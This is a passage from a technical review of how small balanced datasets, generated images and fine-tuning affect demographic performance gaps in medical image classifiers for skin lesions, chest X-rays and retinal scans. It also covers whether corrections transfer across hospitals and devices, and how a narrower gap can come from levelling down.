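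The agreement probably makes the generated images look better than they are, because most of the 62,829 real slices that trained the generator would also have been in the reference set. The threshold of 1,500 slices represents only around 17 patients, since each patient in the small test set supplied about 90. Slices from one patient look much alike, so test sizes should be measured in patients.

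### A small balanced set of chest X-rays

*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a balanced set from the NIH collection, with equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women for each disease. The researchers wanted at least 50 images per group for each disease, but only six of the 14 diseases had enough. Even then, they had to accept 47 women and 53 men among the older patients with oedema.

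The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and several medical versions of it. These models can classify an image without further training by comparing it with written descriptions of each disease. The researchers trained them on 840 of the 1,200 images for up to 150 epochs, kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on another 120, and tested on the remaining 240.

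Fine-tuning improved diagnosis but mostly widened the gaps between groups. Fine-tuning all the weights of one version of the MedCLIP model raised the share of images it diagnosed correctly from 49.4 to 59.6%. MedCLIP's equalised odds gap between the sexes rose from 2.3 to 6.8%. The gap narrowed only in GLoRIA, another medical model, where it fell from 2.9 to 1.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of balanced fine-tuning depends mainly on the model.

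However, the result is weak evidence about correcting bias. None of these models had been trained on the NIH images, and most were learning the task while also adjusting to a new mix of patients. A model that is often wrong for everyone can have a small gap, which may widen as the model improves. The test set also had only 20 images per disease and sex, so one image changed the share recognised by 5 percentage points. Still, the study shows that equal cells and several hundred images do not guarantee a smaller gap, and that searching a large public collection may yield very few usable images.

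### Generated images

A generator can make as many images as needed for every cell. Ibrahim and colleagues generated a balanced pre-training set of 40,000 slices, with 2,000 in each cell. They trained the classifier on these for 20 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 15 epochs on 585 real slices at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. This procedure, which they call FT-Balanced, outperformed training on all the real slices.

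The order of training mattered. In five paired runs, the researchers compared this procedure with training once on a mixture of the same 40,000 generated slices and 500 real ones.

| Training | Average coefficient | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Generated and real slices mixed | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| Generated slices first, then real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

In the mixture, generated slices outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1, so the real slices had little influence on the updates. Training on the real slices last let the classifier adjust to real scans. Mixing worked better when there were many real images. With 40,000 real and 40,000 generated slices, the average coefficient was about 0.85, but the lowest group coefficient was still only 0.31.

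The small real set in FT-Balanced is not balanced, so the results cannot show how many real balanced images a hospital needs to correct a finished model. The researchers describe the method as 100 times more efficient with real data, but that comparison leaves out the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator. A hospital would need less real data only if someone else had already built a suitable generator. Each patient supplied about 100 training slices, so the 585 real slices could come from anywhere between six and several hundred people.

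Generated images may also not match their group labels. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of generated images but the requested age group in only 33 to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier made some of those errors itself, but a dataset balanced by requested age may be much less balanced by the age the images show.

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report that training on generated chest X-rays improved classification and significantly reduced differences between demographic groups. This supports using generated images beyond CT scans, though the evidence is for training a classifier, not specifically for correcting one with a small balanced set.

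### Fine-tuning on the under-represented group alone

A hospital could avoid discarding images of the larger group by leaving that group out of fine-tuning. Wang, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction*, trained a network on everyone, then made a copy for each under-represented group and fine-tuned it only on that group's patients. Each patient's group determines which model makes the prediction. Separate models prevent the correction for one group from harming another, which could happen if a single model were fine-tuned only on the smaller group.

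These tests used tables of patient data instead of images. One dataset had 304 patient records for predicting heart disease. The other had artificial financial records for predicting dementia, built to match statistics from real people, about 80% of whom were white. The gap here is the average distance between each group's sensitivity and the mean over all groups.

| Method | Heart disease, by age: gap | Heart disease: accuracy | Dementia, by race: gap | Dementia: accuracy |
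|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.152 | 0.836 | 0.102 | 0.804 |
| Fine-tuning on each group | 0.015 | 0.828 | 0.011 | 0.795 |
| Resampling | 0.022 | 0.813 | 0.062 | 0.794 |
| Separate models from scratch | 0.037 | 0.687 | 0.099 | 0.796 |

In the dementia data, fine-tuning a network trained on everyone worked better for Asian patients than training a separate model for them. Sensitivity was 0.085 without correction, 0.302 with a separate model and 0.522 with fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on data with equally large racial groups, the remaining gaps between groups differed by no more than about a point across methods, so the advantage of fine-tuning came from dealing with scarce data.

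The test set for the heart data was a fifth of the records, or about 61 people across three age groups. Differences such as 0.015 and 0.022 mean little at that size. The dementia set could be much larger, but its groups differ only in the ways the generator of its artificial data was built to reproduce. The researchers leave finding the minimum amount of data per group to future work.

For images, a set with only one group needs no matching of disease frequencies across groups, as with the single-age X-ray sets in Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues' experiment. These tests did not examine this advantage of the method. The method does not remove a false link between disease and something other than group, such as a chest drain, and it requires knowing every patient's group at the time of diagnosis.

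### An experiment to find the minimum

None of these studies varies only the number of diseased patients in the smallest cell. To measure the effect of that number, an experiment could fine-tune one skin classifier, trained mostly on lighter skin, on balanced sets with 10, 30, 60 and 150 melanomas per group. At each size, it would vary the number of healthy patients separately to see whether they help. It would also include unbalanced sets with the same number of images and melanomas, since any further training might improve the model.

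The comparison should cover balance-only fine-tuning, last-layer retraining, guided fine-tuning, and a separate cut-off for each group, which needs no training. The learning rate and number of updates should be tuned separately for each method, using only images held out from the balanced set. Without this tuning, a method could fail just because its weights had barely changed. At least ten random draws of each set would show how often a hospital with that many patients would get a poor result by chance.

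If fine-tuning behaves like unsupervised anomaly detection, the experiment would need to test only a few mixes of groups, and most of the computing could go towards testing different set sizes. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* examined models that learn what normal images look like and flag images that differ. A group's AUC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data, and results at shares of 0 and 100% predicted those in between with an average error of about 0.006.

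The minimum would be the fewest melanomas per group at which the gap narrows in at least nine of ten draws and neither group's AUC falls. Most of this experiment could use public data. The held-out ISIC images probably include about 150 melanomas on darker skin, and Fitzpatrick-17k has roughly 700 malignant lesions on darker skin for testing, enough to measure a sensitivity gap to within about 4 points. Repeating the experiment on chest X-rays would show whether the minimum is similar for another kind of image.

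## Whether the gain reaches other hospitals and other imaging devices

A balanced set large enough to narrow the gap on one collection of images may still fail on another. Many studies test this on "external" data, a term with more than one meaning. Yan and colleagues call their balanced set external because the source model had not trained on it, but they took it from the held-out fifth of ISIC or MIMIC-CXR. The same hospitals and machines therefore supplied both the training images and the balanced set, and only the test images came from elsewhere.

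What an outside test can show depends on where the balanced set comes from.

| Training images | Balanced set | Test patients | What the design tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital A | Hospital B | Whether a developer can correct a model once for all its users | SWiFT |
| Hospital A | Hospital B | Other patients at hospital B | Whether a hospital can correct a model it has bought | Fine-tuning on DDI |
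| Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Whether a correction made at one hospital helps the next | None found |

There appears to be no study of the last design, although hospitals that share a corrected model would depend on it.

A balanced set from another hospital is harder to use than one from the original collection, because the model must also adjust to new cameras, new patients and perhaps new labelling rules, using the same few hundred images meant to correct the gap between groups. The adjustment could be large, since Alloula and colleagues found that a model's features differ strongly between X-ray views and that leaving out an image source lowers accuracy on images from that source. An improvement is also harder to interpret, because any images from the new hospital might have helped, balanced or not. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to fine-tune a second model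 on the same number of images from that hospital, with the groups in their usual proportions.

A developer might instead fill the smallest group with patients from a second hospital. The share of diseased patients then has to match between the hospitals as well as between the groups. Otherwise the model can learn to predict the disease from differences in how the hospitals' cameras render images.

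### SWiFT's chest X-ray models at two other sites

Yan and colleagues trained networks on 61,502 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, to tell X-rays showing a collapsed lung from those with no finding. They used one balanced set to correct the gap between patients over 65 and younger patients, and another for the gap between the sexes. They then tested the models on 21,040 images from CheXpert, collected at Stanford, and 10,815 from the NIH collection. The table gives the equalised odds gap (EOdds), averaged over five runs.

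| Groups | Network | Test images | Source model | Balance-only | Last layer only | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | ResNet-50 | CheXpert | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| Age | ResNet-50 | NIH | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| Age | DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Age | DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Sex | ResNet-50 | CheXpert | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
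| Sex | ResNet-50 | NIH | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Sex | DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Sex | DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

With ResNet-50, SWiFT halved the age gap on CheXpert but reduced it by only a fifth on the NIH images. That reduction, 0.016, is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the source model's results on the NIH images (0.018). The gap may have shrunk less on the NIH images because the patients over 65 differ between the two sites. The NIH collection, unlike the other two, has hardly any patients aged 80 or over, so a correction that mainly helps the model with very old patients would have little to improve there.

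The choice of network mattered at least as much as the hospital. With DenseNet-121, SWiFT reduced the age gap by 13% on CheXpert and 11% on the NIH images, and both reductions were smaller than the variation between runs. The network's AUC for age on CheXpert also fell by 0.001. Yan and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's dense connections and large number of weights make it prone to overfitting. But DenseNet-121 has about 8 million weights, a third as many as ResNet-50, so the number of weights can't be the reason.

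Balance-only fine-tuning barely changed the gap, which rose in five of the eight comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Every change was smaller than 0.01. Refitting only the last layer, which achieved most of SWiFT's fairness gain for skin tone, widened the gap in six of the eight.

The sex gaps were already small, and SWiFT narrowed three of the four. But it increased the statistical parity difference (SPD) between the sexes on the NIH images, from 0.031 to 0.040 with ResNet-50 and from 0.030 to 0.039 with DenseNet-121. The SPD can rise even as error rates become more equal, if the earlier errors had partly hidden a real difference in how often each sex has the disease.

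Collapsed lungs were more common in some age groups than in others on CheXpert. The ResNet-50 source model had an SPD of 0.109 there, more than its error gaps could have produced if the condition were equally common at all ages. An SPD of zero would therefore have been the wrong target.

The study has no results for held-out MIMIC-CXR images, so we can't tell how much of any gain on that dataset carried over to the other sites. DenseNet's small improvement could mean that the correction did not transfer, or that it hardly worked on MIMIC-CXR images either. Yang and colleagues tested other methods on both the original dataset and data from other sites. In only half of their comparisons was the gap between groups on the original dataset a reasonable guide to the gap elsewhere.

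### Two other corrections tested away from home

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, also corrected a chest X-ray model, a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert, using CheXpert images and tested it at another hospital. They kept the model's features fixed and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They chose the XGBoost settings using a score that rises with performance and falls with gaps in performance by sex, age and race.

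They combined this with active learning, in which software repeatedly picks the images with the least certain model predictions and adds them to the training set. The set grew from 15,000 labelled images to 35,000 over ten rounds of 2,000. It was not balanced by group and was far larger than any of SWiFT's balanced sets.

According to the paper, the combination reduced the gaps by sex, age and race more than any alternative on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, though the MIMIC-CXR results appear only in a bar chart. This is still evidence that refitting the last part of a model can help at a second hospital, in contrast to the last-layer results in the SWiFT study. The two studies differ in classifier type, number of images and how they measure the gap.

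Mottez and colleagues compared groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which makes the result hard to interpret because a model that guesses at random scores the same as the disease frequency. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients' X-rays show an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients' X-rays, so guessing alone would produce a gap of 6.8 points for that condition. The source model's racial gap, averaged over four conditions, was 8.7 points. Part of that gap may reflect how common the diseases are in each group, and that part would change at a hospital with different disease rates even if the model worked equally well there.

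The makeup of each racial group also differs between the datasets. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* compares samples in which Black patients account for 7% of the scans from CheXpert and 19% of those from MIMIC-CXR. Women make up 49% of the Black patients in the CheXpert sample and 60% in the MIMIC-CXR sample. A smaller racial gap in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert could therefore partly reflect a different mix of ages and sexes within each racial group.

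Mottez and colleagues also report miss rates for one example, fluid around the lungs in women. The largest difference in miss rates between racial groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The miss rate fell from 15.9 to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4 to 14.3% for Black women, but rose from 13.6 to 13.9% for Asian women. They write that they chose cut-offs to keep sensitivity above 95%, but these miss rates imply a sensitivity of about 85%. The cut-offs may have met the target on other images but not on these.

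*Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) fine-tunes only part of the network to correct bias. The researchers identified the layers that learn to recognise race, then trained the network up to that point to make race harder to detect. They used only images from the original setting.

| Outside test | Source model: AUC | Fine-tuned with outside data: AUC | Debiased with original data: AUC |
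|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Mammograms, mostly from Hispanic patients | 0.80 | – | 0.86 |

The X-ray result suggests that a hospital may not always need to correct a model on its own images. Without any training on the outside data, the debiased model outperformed models that had been fine-tuned with such data. The mammogram result is also notable because the researchers debiased that model on white, Black and Asian patients and then tested it on a largely Hispanic population.

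These figures are averages, however, so they show that diagnosis improved at the outside sites, but not whether the gaps between groups shrank. The X-ray source model also performed close to chance at those sites. It must have relied heavily on some feature of its home images that did not carry over, and the debiasing may have helped by removing that feature, whether or not it had much to do with race.

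### From a dermoscope to a phone

The imaging device can change even when a model stays in the same hospital, for example when a clinic replaces its dermoscopes or lets patients send photographs from home. SWiFT's skin experiments offer some evidence about such changes. Yan and colleagues trained models on dermoscope images from ISIC and used about 11,000 balanced images from the same archive to correct the gap between the sexes. They then tested the models on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy and on the smartphone pictures of PAD-UFES-20.

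| Network | Test images | AUC: source → SWiFT | EOdds: source | EOdds: balance-only | EOdds: SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Atlas (dermoscope) | 0.788 → 0.789 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| ResNet-50 | PAD-UFES-20 (phone) | 0.717 → 0.728 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Atlas (dermoscope) | 0.785 → 0.785 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | PAD-UFES-20 (phone) | 0.599 → 0.631 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

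SWiFT narrowed the gap in all four tests. With ResNet-50 it removed two thirds of the gap on the dermoscope images but only 14% on the phone pictures. With EfficientNet-B3 it removed about half on both. The phone results are very uncertain because PAD-UFES-20 contains only 52 melanomas. If these are split evenly between the sexes, one patient changes the sensitivity for one sex by about 4 points, more than most of the differences in the table.

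Balance-only fine-tuning also narrowed the gap slightly in all four tests, although it had failed for skin tone. The balanced set for sex was three times as large as the one for skin tone, so twenty epochs gave the network about 1,700 updates instead of 560. This fits the suspicion that balance-only fine-tuning failed for skin tone partly because the weights had hardly changed.

SWiFT's skin-tone correction also transferred from dermoscope images to the clinical photographs in Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI, where it cut the gap by about 40% with ResNet-50. A correction can therefore still work on images from a different device. But the patients, the range of diseases and the way doctors confirmed the diagnosis also changed, so the results cannot show which change weakened the correction.

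The same problem affects most evidence about imaging devices in dermatology. Tjiu and Lu found that skin classifiers had the highest AUC in specialist clinics and the lowest in smartphone settings, but people who photograph their own moles differ from those whom a doctor refers to a specialist. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC challenge fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. Such a drop could have many causes, because collections of skin images differ in camera, institution, disease frequency, referral threshold and method of confirming diagnoses.

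Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from that of skin tone. They trained a ResNet-50 on dermoscope images of skin cancers and other growths, froze its features, and fitted a new linear classifier to each test collection. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on images like those in training but 0.21 on SCIN, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. SCIN consists mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that the network had not seen. On DDI, where the task was to tell malignant from benign lesions, the largest difference between skin-tone groups was 0.14, and the lightest group had the worst results. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

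SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so the device changed along with the diseases, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The tasks also have different numbers of categories, and the researchers did not adjust the accuracies for this. The 95% confidence interval for the skin-tone gap is wide (0.03 to 0.28) because each group had only 55 to 77 test images.

More informatively, they tried to correct the models locally by refitting the linear classifier on ten labelled SCIN images per category. The network trained on cancers stayed at 0.19, while DermLIP, a model pre-trained on a broad range of skin conditions, reached 0.41. Refitting the last layer on local images can therefore fail when the network's features do not distinguish the diseases the clinic's patients have, however well the images are balanced by skin tone.

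### The same eyes on two devices

In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the imaging device from that of the patient population by using two kinds of retinal image from the same 10,000 patients, all from one eye hospital. The en face image is a flat view computed from a three-dimensional scan, and the other comes from a scanning laser ophthalmoscope (SLO), which sweeps a laser across the eye. The researchers used the en face images of 8,000 patients to train a model to detect glaucoma, then tested it on both kinds of image from the other 2,000.

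| Patients | AUC, en face images | AUC, SLO images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.803 | 0.537 |
| White | 0.815 | 0.524 |
| Asian | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| Black | 0.730 | 0.511 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.806 | 0.539 |
| Hispanic | 0.727 | 0.501 |
| Men | 0.806 | 0.536 |
| Women | 0.796 | 0.538 |

The patients and their diagnoses stayed the same, so the change of image alone reduced the model almost to guessing. A model that is close to guessing for every group has little room for gaps between them, and for glaucoma the gaps shrank. The difference between the best- and worst-served racial groups fell from 0.085 to 0.044, and the difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients fell from 0.079 to 0.038. Tian and colleagues write that gaps generally grow when the device changes, and they did grow in four of the six comparisons on a different task, outlining parts of the optic nerve.

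The ethnic gap returned when the model recovered some of its accuracy. Without using any SLO images, the researchers trained a model with invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features whose link with the diagnosis stays the same across settings. Its AUC on SLO images was 0.672 overall, 0.677 for non-Hispanic patients and 0.558 for Hispanic patients. That gap of 0.119 is larger than the one on the original device, although it is based on only about 80 Hispanic patients. A hospital should therefore measure the gap again after adapting a model to a new scanner, because a small gap before adaptation may only mean that the model performed poorly for both groups.

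Methods aimed at fairness did not solve the problem. Group DRO, which prioritises the worst-served group during training, had an AUC of 0.530 on SLO images, no better than ordinary training. Tian and colleagues added a module that takes the patient's group as an input and emphasises different parts of the image accordingly. The module raised the AUC of the best method from 0.672 to between 0.674 and 0.696, depending on the attribute. It narrowed the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients from 0.119 to 0.100 but slightly widened the gap between racial groups, from 0.009 to 0.014. Tian and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on a small balanced set of SLO images, though their paired data would suit it well.

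### Correcting a model with images from the new site

Daneshjou and colleagues tested whether images from a new site can close the gap there. They collected existing photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford's clinics, which staff usually took with a clinic smartphone from about six inches away. For each lesion on darker skin, they looked for one on lighter skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. Matching by period kept improvements in phone cameras from affecting one group more than the other. The resulting DDI collection has 208 images of the lightest skin types, 207 of the darkest and 241 in between. The lightest and darkest groups are also balanced by diagnosis, with 49 and 48 malignant lesions.

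They fine-tuned two classifiers on 60% of the images, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for 20 random splits. One classifier, DeepDerm, had originally been trained on both dermoscope images and clinical photographs. The other had been trained only on the dermoscope images of HAM10000.

| Classifier | Lighter skin, AUC: before → after | Darker skin, AUC: before → after |
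|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

The gap closed in both classifiers, and results improved for both groups. The HAM10000 model is the more interesting case because it had to adapt from dermoscope images to phone photos. If that were the only change, both groups should have shared the gain, but almost all of it was on darker skin.

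Balance-only fine-tuning of all the weights succeeded here with about 390 images, although it had failed with 3,600 in the SWiFT study. One possible explanation is that the DDI images came from the clinics where the researchers tested the model. Another is that the researchers trained for up to 500 epochs, at a learning rate 500 times the one Yan and colleagues used for their source model. The two rates are not directly comparable because the training algorithms differ, but the weights must have changed far more.

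Of the 48 malignant lesions on darker skin in DDI, 32 were uncommon diseases, compared with 7 of the 49 on lighter skin. The researchers had accepted a similar diagnosis when they could not find an exact match. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved performance on darker skin partly by teaching the models about uncommon cancers. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because before fine-tuning both models performed worse on darker skin even when the test included only common diseases.

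Each test split also contained only about ten malignant lesions on darker skin, and all 20 splits drew on the same 48. With so few cancers, the AUC for one group is uncertain by about ±0.08. The reported confidence interval for the HAM10000 model on darker skin, 0.74 to 0.80, is much narrower because it mainly describes how the average varies between splits.

Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to close the gap without DDI images. They retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods, including group DRO, that aim to make a model work equally well across image sources. The gap remained, with an AUC on DDI of 0.61 to 0.63 for lighter skin and 0.45 to 0.50 for darker skin. The original data contained mostly white patients, and balancing image sources instead of skin tones did not make up for this.

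*DDI-CoCo* (2024) repeats the fine-tuning result with models trained on ISIC 2019. Before fine-tuning, the models did better when the lesion's colour contrasted strongly with the surrounding skin. Fine-tuning on DDI images narrowed both this gap and the gap between skin tones. Colour contrast may explain part of the skin-tone gap. If so, a set balanced by skin tone alone could still contain too few low-contrast lesions. The study uses the same 656 DDI photographs, so it does not confirm that the correction works on other patients.

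Training on local images does not always change the gap. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) adapted a model for 419 skin conditions to Stanford's remote consultation service. They kept 80% of about 2,270 usable cases for testing and drew extra training examples from the rest, favouring conditions that were rare in the original data. The share of cases in which the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses rose by about 13 percentage points. Retraining the whole network and refitting only its last layer worked about equally well.

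This adaptation did not change how evenly the model performed across demographic groups. The researchers had balanced the data by disease, not by demographic group, and even before adaptation they had found no significant link between errors and age, sex or skin type. Only 63 cases had a recorded skin type in the two darkest categories, so the study could have missed a large gap. Its evidence on devices is stronger. Before adaptation, the model's top-three accuracy was 73.6% on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% on those taken by patients, a small difference even though patients' photographs are often of lower quality.

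### Where corrections held, and a trial to settle the question

The source model's AUC on a hospital's images could be a rough guide to how much of the gap SWiFT will remove there. The study tested each corrected network on two outside collections, which gives eight pairs of results across skin tone, sex and age. In seven pairs, SWiFT removed a larger share of the gap on the collection where the source model had the higher AUC. For example, the ResNet-50 source model for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.871 on CheXpert and 0.785 on the NIH images, and SWiFT removed 51% of the age gap on CheXpert and 21% on the NIH images. The exception was EfficientNet-B3 for skin tone. The guide is only rough because some of the differences are tiny and the pairs share models and test images. The pattern is plausible, though, because a low AUC suggests that the core features no longer work well on the new images,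 and a correction made elsewhere relies on those features.

The retinal images are the extreme case, because the model performed so poorly on the new device that making its performance more equal between groups would not have made it useful. A hospital should therefore check a model's AUC on its own images before considering a bias correction developed elsewhere. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the hospital needs to adapt the model first and then measure the gap between groups.

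The evidence conflicts on whether the correction should use local images. Fine-tuning on DDI closed a gap at the site that supplied the images, while SWiFT's imported corrections usually left a substantial part of the gap. But the debiased chest X-ray model outperformed local fine-tuning without using any local data. These studies used different models, tasks and measures, and none compared how much of the gap remained after an imported correction and after a local one.

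A trial could settle this by giving the same source model to several hospitals and comparing five versions at each:

1. the model without any correction;
2. the model fine-tuned on a balanced set from the original hospital;
3. the model fine-tuned on a balanced set of the same size from the hospital itself;
4. the model fine-tuned on equally many of the hospital's images in their ordinary mix;
5. the original model with a separate cut-off for each group, set on the same local images.

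If the second version narrows the gap as much as the third at nearly every hospital, a developer can correct the model once for everyone. If only the third works, each hospital needs its own balanced set. If the fourth does equally well, the gain comes from using local images rather than from balancing them. The fifth would show whether anyone needs to change the weights. Testing the third version at the other hospitals as well would provide the missing test of whether a correction made at one hospital transfers to another.

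Each hospital should test all five versions on the same patients. By the earlier calculation, about 300 diseased patients per group would then be enough there. To separate the effect of the device from that of the population, staff could photograph every lesion with both a dermoscope and a phone, as Tian and colleagues did with two kinds of retinal image.

The number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a correction fails at a share $f$ of all hospitals, and researchers test it at $k$ hospitals chosen at random. The chance that it works at all $k$ is $(1-f)^k$. A correction that fails at 78% of hospitals therefore still has a 5% chance of working at both hospitals in a two-hospital test. With ten test hospitals, a correction that fails at 26% of hospitals has the same 5% chance of working at all ten. Most of the studies above tested each correction at only one or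 two outside sites.

Researchers could start testing whether a correction transfers by using existing data. Five of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used have labels for fluid around the lungs. If the smallest of these, VinDr, is used only for testing, there are 36 ways to choose separate collections for training, correction and testing. These combinations would not count as 36 separate hospitals, since they reuse the same five collections, but they would show how often a correction fails on a different collection.

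## Whether a smaller gap means better diagnosis for the worse-served group

A correction can close the gap between two groups without improving diagnosis for either. In the opening example, the classifier found 64 of 80 melanomas on lighter skin and 12 of 20 on darker skin, a sensitivity gap of 0.20. The table shows four ways to bring that gap to zero.

| Change | Found on lighter skin (of 80) | Found on darker skin (of 20) | Sensitivity gap | All melanomas found |
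|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 12 | 0.20 | 76 |
| Raise darker skin to 80% | 64 | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Meet at 70% | 56 | 14 | 0 | 70 |
| Lower lighter skin to 60% | 48 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| Call every lesion benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two changes are pure levelling down. Meeting at 70% means finding two more melanomas on darker skin but missing eight more on lighter skin, and the eight additional misses do not contribute to the two additional detections.

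Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why engineers often end up with a compromise like this. They usually look for the most accurate model among those with a small gap. Reversing the result of a patient with a 55% chance of disease loses an average of 0.1 correct answers, while reversing one with a 90% chance loses 0.8. Engineers can therefore close the gap with the least loss of accuracy by reversing borderline results in both groups, from healthy to ill in the worse-served group and from ill to healthy in the other. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other group's original level would mean flagging patients with lower and lower predicted chances of disease, which reduces accuracy more.

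### Smaller gaps from worse models

The clearest case is from Xue and colleagues, who used last-layer retraining to try to correct the gap between the sexes on the smartphone pictures of PAD-UFES-20. The retrained model had an equalised odds gap (EOdds) of only 0.0007 and an accuracy of 0.964, but its AUC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. Of the 1,495 images, 1,443 were benign, so calling every lesion benign would give an accuracy of 0.965. The retrained model almost certainly missed all or nearly all of the 52 cancers. Retraining did not cause the poor diagnosis, since the source model's AUC was already only 0.506, but someone looking only at the EOdds would think the retraining had worked.

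In another of their tests, the source model did have some diagnostic ability. FairPrune, a method that deletes weights to make a network fairer, cut the skin-tone gap on DDI from 0.129 to 0.002. But the AUC fell from 0.646 to 0.536, and accuracy was 0.737, slightly below the 0.740 from calling everything benign. Xue and colleagues comment that good fairness is easier to achieve with features that are less useful for diagnosis.

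Yan and colleagues report milder cases. On the dermoscope images of the Atlas collection, FairPrune reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.031 to 0.018, while the AUC fell from 0.788 to 0.691. DiffPrune, a similar method, reduced the gap to 0.012 and the AUC to 0.768. The gap can also grow as the AUC falls. With a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, FairPrune lowered the AUC from 0.880 to 0.715 and widened the gap between the sexes from 0.010 to 0.019.

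Yan and colleagues describe pruning as levelling down, in which every group loses accuracy. Their results make this plausible but don't prove it, because they report AUC only for both sexes combined.

### Results for the worst-served group after SWiFT

Yan and colleagues report the lowest group AUC only for their tests with more than two groups. Adding the gap to that figure gives the highest group AUC.

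| | Fitzpatrick-17k, six skin types | CheXpert, five age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group AUC | 0.589 → 0.596 | 0.813 → 0.825 |
| Highest group AUC | 0.637 → 0.626 | 0.885 → 0.893 |
| Gap between them | 0.048 → 0.030 | 0.072 → 0.068 |
| Overall AUC | 0.586 → 0.599 | 0.871 → 0.880 |

On Fitzpatrick-17k, SWiFT narrowed the gap by 38%, but more than half of that came from worse performance in the best-served group. The worst-served group gained 0.007, well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.021). On CheXpert the gap narrowed by only 6%, yet the worst-served group gained 0.012, more than twice the standard deviation, and the best-served group improved too. Comparing only the gaps would therefore wrongly suggest that SWiFT helped the worst-served group more on Fitzpatrick-17k.

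SWiFT's best result on Fitzpatrick-17k, with two skin-tone groups, was an overall AUC of 0.668. If the scores of benign and malignant lesions follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC has to flag about 59% of benign lesions to find 80% of malignant ones, compared with about 70% for the source model. The study does not report a separate AUC for darker skin in this test.

A correction can help the worse-served group much more. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned models on DDI images, which greatly improved results on darker skin without worsening them on lighter skin.

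### How researchers first noticed the problem

Two studies from 2022 made levelling down a central concern in image classification. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The table gives percentages averaged over 13 facial attributes. The methods in the first three rows use a separate network for each attribute, and those in the last two use one network for all of them.

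| Training | True positive rate, lower group | True positive rate, higher group | Gap | Accuracy, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3 | 73.9 | 12.5 | 90.1 |
| With a fairness term in the loss | 52.3 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 87.9 |
| With generated images for the weaker group | 59.8 | 74.1 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary, shared network | 57.1 | 72.3 | 15.2 | 89.5 |
| Reweighted images, shared network | 59.7 | 67.4 | 7.7 | 89.1 |

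The fairness term lowered the true positive rate by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other, which removed 70% of the gap. Zietlow and colleagues instead recommend judging models by the accuracy of the worst-performing group, and their method of generating images raised that accuracy slightly. But the method also widened the gap and lowered the weaker group's true positive rate, which would mean more missed cases if the task were diagnosis.

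Reweighting, the method in the table closest to fine-tuning on a balanced set, halved the gap. It raised the worse-served group's true positive rate by almost 3 points and lowered the better-served group's by 5. The paper's conclusion that existing methods worsen results for every group is therefore largely true of accuracy but not of true positive rates.

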